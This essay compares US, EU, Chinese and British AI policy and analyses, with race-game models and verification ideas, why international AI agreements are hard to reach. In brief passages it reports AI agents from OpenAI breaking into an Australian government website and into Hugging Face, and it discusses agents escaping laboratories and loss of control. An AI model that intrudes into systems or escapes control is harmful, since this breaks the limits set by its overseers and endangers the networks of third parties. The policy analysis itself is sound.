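In a speech about the EU budget in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that when governments negotiated the current budget they had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that "we expect this to happen already next year". Scientists later asked her to retract the claim. The Commission gave the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, evidence for the claim that included statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. Like AISI, the Commission had relied partly on the companies, but it passed on their forecast with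 fewer caveats.

The EU's other main worry is falling behind. In *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, calculated that the EU needed €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year. About 70% of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, had come from the United States since 2017. Draghi blamed scarce capital, a fragmented market and regulation. He counted around 100 EU technology laws and singled out the AI Act's compute threshold, which some leading models already exceeded. In September 2025 he called for a pause in applying the Act's high-risk rules until officials better understood their drawbacks.

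The Commission proposed a delay two months later, in what became known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| AI Act duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
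| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. This is a fair point, because a hospital cannot easily prove that its software meets an unfinished standard. Campaigners such as European Digital Rights saw the wider package of changes to digital law as a retreat from protecting people's rights. Job applicants rejected by biased software will now wait 16 months longer for these protections. Faster AI progress does not make that delay more sensible, because biased hiring software was already a problem before frontier models existed.

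The Omnibus also shows that the EU can legislate quickly. It went from proposal to law in just over eight months, compared with 39 months for the AI Act. Postponing a duty is easier than designing one, and the approaching deadline of August 2026 put pressure on lawmakers to act. But the pacing problem does not fully explain slow legislation if lawmakers can move this fast when they agree.

Six days after the Omnibus came into force, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the newest and most capable models came under enforcement first. The EU's code of practice lists four systemic risks that developers of the strongest models must examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

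The EU is delaying its high-risk rules, which apply to thousands of European businesses that build or use AI. It is still enforcing its rules for the most capable models, which apply to a handful of developers, most of them American. If the EU wants growth at home and protection from foreign models, it has an obvious reason to relax the first set and keep the second. The Commission has not stated this motive, which is inferred from who benefits.

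Europe is also trying to build its own AI capacity. In February 2025 von der Leyen launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres called gigafactories, and insisted that the AI race was "far from over". The EU has nothing like the American security memorandum. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes. The Commission therefore acts mainly through market rules, even when it is worried about weapons.

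### China: one word for safety and security

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke of the "rapid evolution" of a new generation of AI, and said it brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He told officials to face up to the gaps in China's basic research and core technology, and to rely on Chinese strengths to close them. He also called for risk warnings and emergency response systems so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable.

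China's growth policy is far more specific. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for AI Plus, a programme to put AI into research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan sets a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but does not explain how officials should measure this. The targets are about using AI rather than building the most capable model. That fits a country with a large manufacturing sector and restricted access to American chips, since a factory can gain a lot from a model slightly behind the frontier.

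China's main official account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and updated a year later. It covers faulty models, misuse and wider social effects. The first edition included the risk that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control, and the second made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is only guidance, and it does not set a level of ability at which a company must stop training a model.

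China makes binding rules mostly for services that reach the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI commit the state to weighing development and security equally, and require content to uphold "core socialist values". They do not cover organisations that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public, so they would not have covered an experimental agent before it escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Cybersecurity law might still apply to any break-in. American testing before release and British regulation "at the point of use" leave a similar gap.

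The newest rules cover human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that required providers to watch for emotional dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and pass the conversation to a human if someone threatened suicide. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, less than seven months later. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that the two companies, among China's largest technology firms, were withdrawing features before the rules took effect.

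China has turned a draft into binding AI rules faster than any Western government in this comparison. Its regulators can issue interim measures without a parliamentary vote, and companies have strong reasons not to resist. The same process also harms the public, because it lets the state restrict political speech with little debate.

Chinese leaders usually pair development with security, much as British ministers do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so foreign readers often have to guess whether a translated promise of "AI safety" refers to making software reliable, controlling information or protecting the state.

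Observers also have to guess how China's leadership would choose if development and security conflicted. The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, which could mean that leaders had put development first or that drafters could not agree. The framework's passage on loss of control does not show that Xi shares the fear, because a standards committee can write about a danger that the Politburo rarely discusses. The lack of well-known Chinese incidents like the American ones is weak evidence of safety, since the public might not hear of them.

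### Why similar evidence led to different agendas

Where the frontier AI companies are based explains much of how governments weigh growth against security. The United States has most of them, so American officials see more to lose from slowing down. The EU mostly buys models from foreign companies and can regulate them without endangering many European developers. China has strong developers but fears dependence on foreign chips, so it is drawn to both wide use of existing models and technical self-reliance. Britain has few leading developers but has expert testers, so it spends money on testing and looks for partners.

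Ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden governed a country with the same companies and chose compulsory reporting. US policy changed in 2025 because of an election. In Europe, concern about competitiveness grew between the passage of the AI Act and the Omnibus, and the compliance deadline for businesses came closer, but the evidence on AI's dangers did not weaken.

Each government's legal powers then shaped how it responded to its fears. A US president can sign an order quickly but cannot easily make it last. The European Commission can regulate the EU market but has no military, and a Chinese agency can impose binding rules on companies within months. Each government tends to describe the AI problem as one that its existing powers can solve. This may be why they pay the least attention to harm inside a developer's own laboratory, since none of them has much experience regulating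 a product before it is sold.

| Government | On the speed of progress | Fears most | Puts first | Main actions by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Beyond what "artificial intelligence" once meant | Losing the lead to China; AI cyberattacks | Leadership and military adoption | Repealed the 2023 order; voluntary testing and accord; task force |
| European Union | Human-like reasoning far sooner than expected | Falling behind; harm to rights; systemic risks | Competitiveness within a system of legal duties | Delayed high-risk rules; began enforcing rules for general-purpose models |
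| China | "Rapid evolution" | Foreign dependence and social instability (partly inferred) | Wide adoption and self-reliance, under state control | AI Plus; non-binding safety framework; binding rules for public services |
| Britain | Faster than anyone expected | Cyberattacks; loss of control | Growth, with security as a condition | Expanded AISI; cabinet committee; no frontier AI bill |

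## Why governments seek international agreement and what prevents it

Australia has no frontier AI company to regulate, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into one of its government's websites. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe without cooperating, because such risks cross borders. American officials can regulate frontier AI companies, but they fear that doing so would let China take the lead. A government in either position may want everyone to slow down but refuse to go first.

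### When racing pays

Suppose two equal countries each choose whether to race or to restrain their developers. Each country that races adds a danger D to both. A country that races alone gains a lead worth G, and the country it leaves behind loses F. With invented values of 5 for G, 8 for F and 3 for D, each country's results are as follows.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −11 |
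| **Race** | 2 | −6 |

Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 2 instead of 0, and if the rival races, it yields −6 instead of −11. Both countries therefore race and end up with −6, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does little to help, since each side gains by breaking it.

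If the danger D is 6 instead of 3, the game changes.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −14 |
| **Race** | −1 | −12 |

Each country now prefers to restrain if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each country therefore has to trust the other to restrain, and with these numbers it should restrain only if it thinks the chance of that is at least two-thirds.

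In general, a country is better off racing against a restrained rival when G is larger than D, and against a racing rival when F is larger than D. If D, the danger, is larger than both, each country should stop even without a treaty. Much of the disagreement over AI is about these quantities. Jay Clayton was claiming that F is large when he warned about not being first, while AISI's letter to Burnham was mainly about D.

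The size of a country's lead affects how much it loses by pausing while its rival keeps going. A country that is a year ahead can pause for three months and still be in front, so it loses little. If two countries are level, one that pauses alone falls behind.

Checking compliance can make an agreement hold even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating government with probability q before it gains any lead, and its rival then races too. The expected gain from cheating is 2(1 − q) − 6q, or 2 − 8q, which is negative once q exceeds 25%. Inspectors could therefore deter cheating even if they missed most violations, provided they caught the rest before the cheating government gained a lead.

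### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster in which everyone gets nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

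Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then roughly what winning is worth to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore leaves the leader alone only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The highest safety level the leader can choose without falling behind is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between competitors, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead cuts it to 60%. The formula therefore offers some support for both diplomacy, which could reduce enmity, and export controls, which could widen the lead.

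Surprisingly, the danger in the model grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and about their own. In one case, two teams have full enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%. Teams that learn they have a big lead become more careful, but close races are more common, and in those the leader cuts safety to almost nothing.

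This result is less awkward than it looks for governments that want companies to disclose more, because the harmful information in the model is about who is ahead. The teams have no agreement to comply with, so the model does not cover disclosures about compliance. Inspectors could confirm that a company had run the required tests without publishing its scores, whereas public rankings of the most capable models reveal which companies are ahead.

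### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal to control the most advanced AI. Its text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
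2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. But the signatories did not create the institution themselves. Their appeal is not binding, sets no thresholds and establishes no testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

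The 22 names on the launch list include leaders or ministers from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post. France was absent even though President Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN that week.

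A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. One more country may have joined, but the original list also has 21 entries if the EU counts as one. The list remained open to other leaders.

On 9 November, Macron launched his own appeal, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six governments signed it, and of these only France was missing from the September list. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, but Google and Meta did not. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the appeal lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI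 firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). That is true, but the signatures show that American companies will make promises to foreign governments that their own government has declined to make.

### The Manchester compact

Britain was not on the September list, although Burnham told the UN that same week that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" close to both the United States and the EU, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). That role may have made Britain reluctant to join one side first. Britain also depends on American goodwill for access to new models, and it had sided with the United States before, when both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025.

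Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester compact" when its leaders meet there on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK lists his four principles:

- Humans keep control of AI systems and can identify problems and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, including through science and medicine.

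Burnham explained in a speech that his precedent is the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 formed small working groups to draft principles that each country then put into practice (*Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU*, ABC Color, Paraguay, 2026). The comparison makes his plan look more promising than it is, because in 2008 the losses had already happened and every member had banks to protect. Only a few G20 members have frontier AI companies, and the disaster Burnham wants to prevent has not occurred.

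Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit, The Straits Times reported. The summit comes fourteen months after his UN speech, and at AISI's later rate, the length of cyber task that AI can complete would grow almost eightfold in that time. He wants the work to start as soon as Britain takes over the presidency from the United States in Miami in December. But Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico investigation, says that he will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead. Few people in government seem to know what form the compact will take. One senior figure described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing".

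According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, which makes the delay more serious. If a bill followed the summit and took two years, its duties would begin about three years after Burnham warned MPs of a tipping point. Waiting makes some sense for rules that would drive companies abroad, but much less for incident reporting, which Britain could require now and later offer to other countries as a working example.

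Burnham also has to move the G20 away from a position it took only recently. In early September 2026, all its members, including Britain, backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones and demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). These principles suit incident reports, which cover demonstrated problems, but are hard to reconcile with rules against a loss of control that has not yet happened.

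President Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle than the text. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The G20 can adopt a declaration without Washington. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes how it did so in Johannesburg in 2025, when the American delegation stayed away. But a compact adopted without the United States would leave out the government with authority over most frontier developers.

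### Washington and Beijing

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. After he and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their published accounts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, differ little except in vocabulary.

| | White House | China's State Council |
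|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Neither the United States nor China promised to slow down, limit a model or let the other inspect anything. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

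Trump and Xi met again in China that month. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves a strike or only watches a screen. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer commitment in November 2024, when both governments published summaries saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines unless there are clear limits on which decisions stay with people. It is also unclear whether the two sides have held the dialogue session they promised for November.

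The incident channel is probably the most useful part of the deal because it doesn't depend on trust. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for an attack. Both governments would want Washington to explain quickly what had happened. They share this interest in both of the games above, even while they race.

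A communication channel between rival governments helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An escaped AI agent raises a further problem, because a government cannot warn its rival about an incident that its own companies have not yet noticed or reported. OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own systems.

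### The UN's scientific panel

Governments that distrust each other's evidence may accept a common source. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to provide one. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as national delegates. According to the UN's timeline, the panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". Its first thematic brief followed in September, according to *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report from El Balad.

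On 21 September, the day Stubb and Støre published their appeal, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" and called on governments to adapt them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The warning came about two months after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. That is quick for an international panel, since the first *International AI Safety Report* took about fourteen months.

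The panel can help governments agree on the size of the danger, which is D in the two tables. If Washington and Beijing both came to believe that D was 6 and not 3, they would be in a stag hunt, in which neither wants to cheat. But the panel relies on what companies disclose, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had to urge experts at frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it. The General Assembly also asked the panel to inform policy without prescribing it, so governments that accept its assessments may still disagree about what to do.

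### What inspectors could check

Støre's comparison with the atomic agency shows why verification is hard. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and point cameras at them, but a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy in hours and hide on ordinary disks.

Specialised chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Large training runs need many thousands of them, in buildings that draw as much power as a town. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a snapshot of the model it is training. The chips' owner would keep a record of every large run, and inspectors would take snapshots from a sample of chips and check that each came from a recorded run.

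The sample could be small. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's declared chips, inspecting n chips at random would find it with probability

1 − 0.99^n

This passes 25% at 29 chips and 95% at 300. In the prisoner's dilemma above, 25% was enough to make cheating unprofitable.

The calculation assumes that a country has declared all its chips, that nobody can tamper with the snapshots, and that inspectors get access. The sample would exclude any chips in a hidden data centre. Manufacturing records could help, since very few factories make the most advanced chips, but they would not show where every smuggled chip went.

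A limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, because the same chips can run agents that write a customer's software and, hours later, agents that design a new model. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would have to see what the agents were working on, which is the information companies guard most closely. Anthropic declined to give British MPs METR's unredacted report, and it would be unlikely to show more to a Chinese inspector.

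### Distrust, open models and access

Distrust remains even where people have designed good inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors and still has none. American sceptics can reasonably fear that China would also sign an AI agreement and secretly break it, and Chinese officials that the United States, which restricts their access to chips, would use a joint slowdown to preserve its lead.

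Open-weight models pose a different problem because no signatory can recall them. In AISI's cyber tests they trail closed models by only four to seven months, so an agreement that covered only closed models would give countries only months to improve their defences. If open models from other countries kept catching up during a pause, the leaders' lead would also shrink, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a smaller lead means less safety. Supporters of open models can answer that sharing also makes losing less harmful, because a country that can download a model that was at the frontier months earlier has less reason to fear falling behind, which lowers both F and enmity.

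Smaller states worry that the leading powers will use safety as a reason to keep AI for themselves. Stubb and Støre's text calls for wider access both to AI's benefits and to the expertise needed to test it. The Johannesburg declaration treated AI mainly as a means of development. Nuclear policy gives these states some grounds for concern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology, but it also permanently divided countries into those allowed the bomb and those not. India refused to sign for that reason and later built nuclear weapons.

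Britain's loss of access to new American models in September shows that even a close ally can be shut out. A good agreement would therefore have to give members something outsiders lack, such as early warnings, defensive tools or a share in testing. In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, was already offering countries like France, Germany and Canada lessons from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

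### Can states without frontier companies change anything?

Critics of these declarations argue that governments with no frontier developers are promising to control something they don't have. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He would rather the EU and the United States enforced their existing laws, including those against computer hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

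Supporters of an agreement usually reply that its signatories control markets, even if they don't control laboratories. In *Statement*, written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) calls on every country to license AI systems and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The EU can already fine developers that break its rules for general-purpose models.

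The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging but imperfect precedent for an international agreement on AI. The countries that signed it in 1987 agreed to protect the ozone layer and to stop trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Staying out meant losing customers, and eventually every country joined. But the United States, the largest producer of these chemicals, supported the treaty from the start. The chemicals also did their damage after companies sold them, whereas an AI company can do harm with a model it never sells.

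Some signatories have considerable leverage despite lacking AI companies. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in principle refuse to supply countries that rejected inspections. But it has restricted ASML's exports to China partly at the urging of the United States, and it is hard to imagine the Dutch restricting exports to the United States itself.

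Agreement among middle powers is therefore unlikely to slow frontier AI development by itself, and Spielkamp is right that it shouldn't delay enforcement at home. It could still produce a shared form for reporting incidents, trained inspectors and tested verification methods. If a serious accident persuaded the US or Chinese government to seek an agreement, it would want an already written proposal that it could adopt within weeks.
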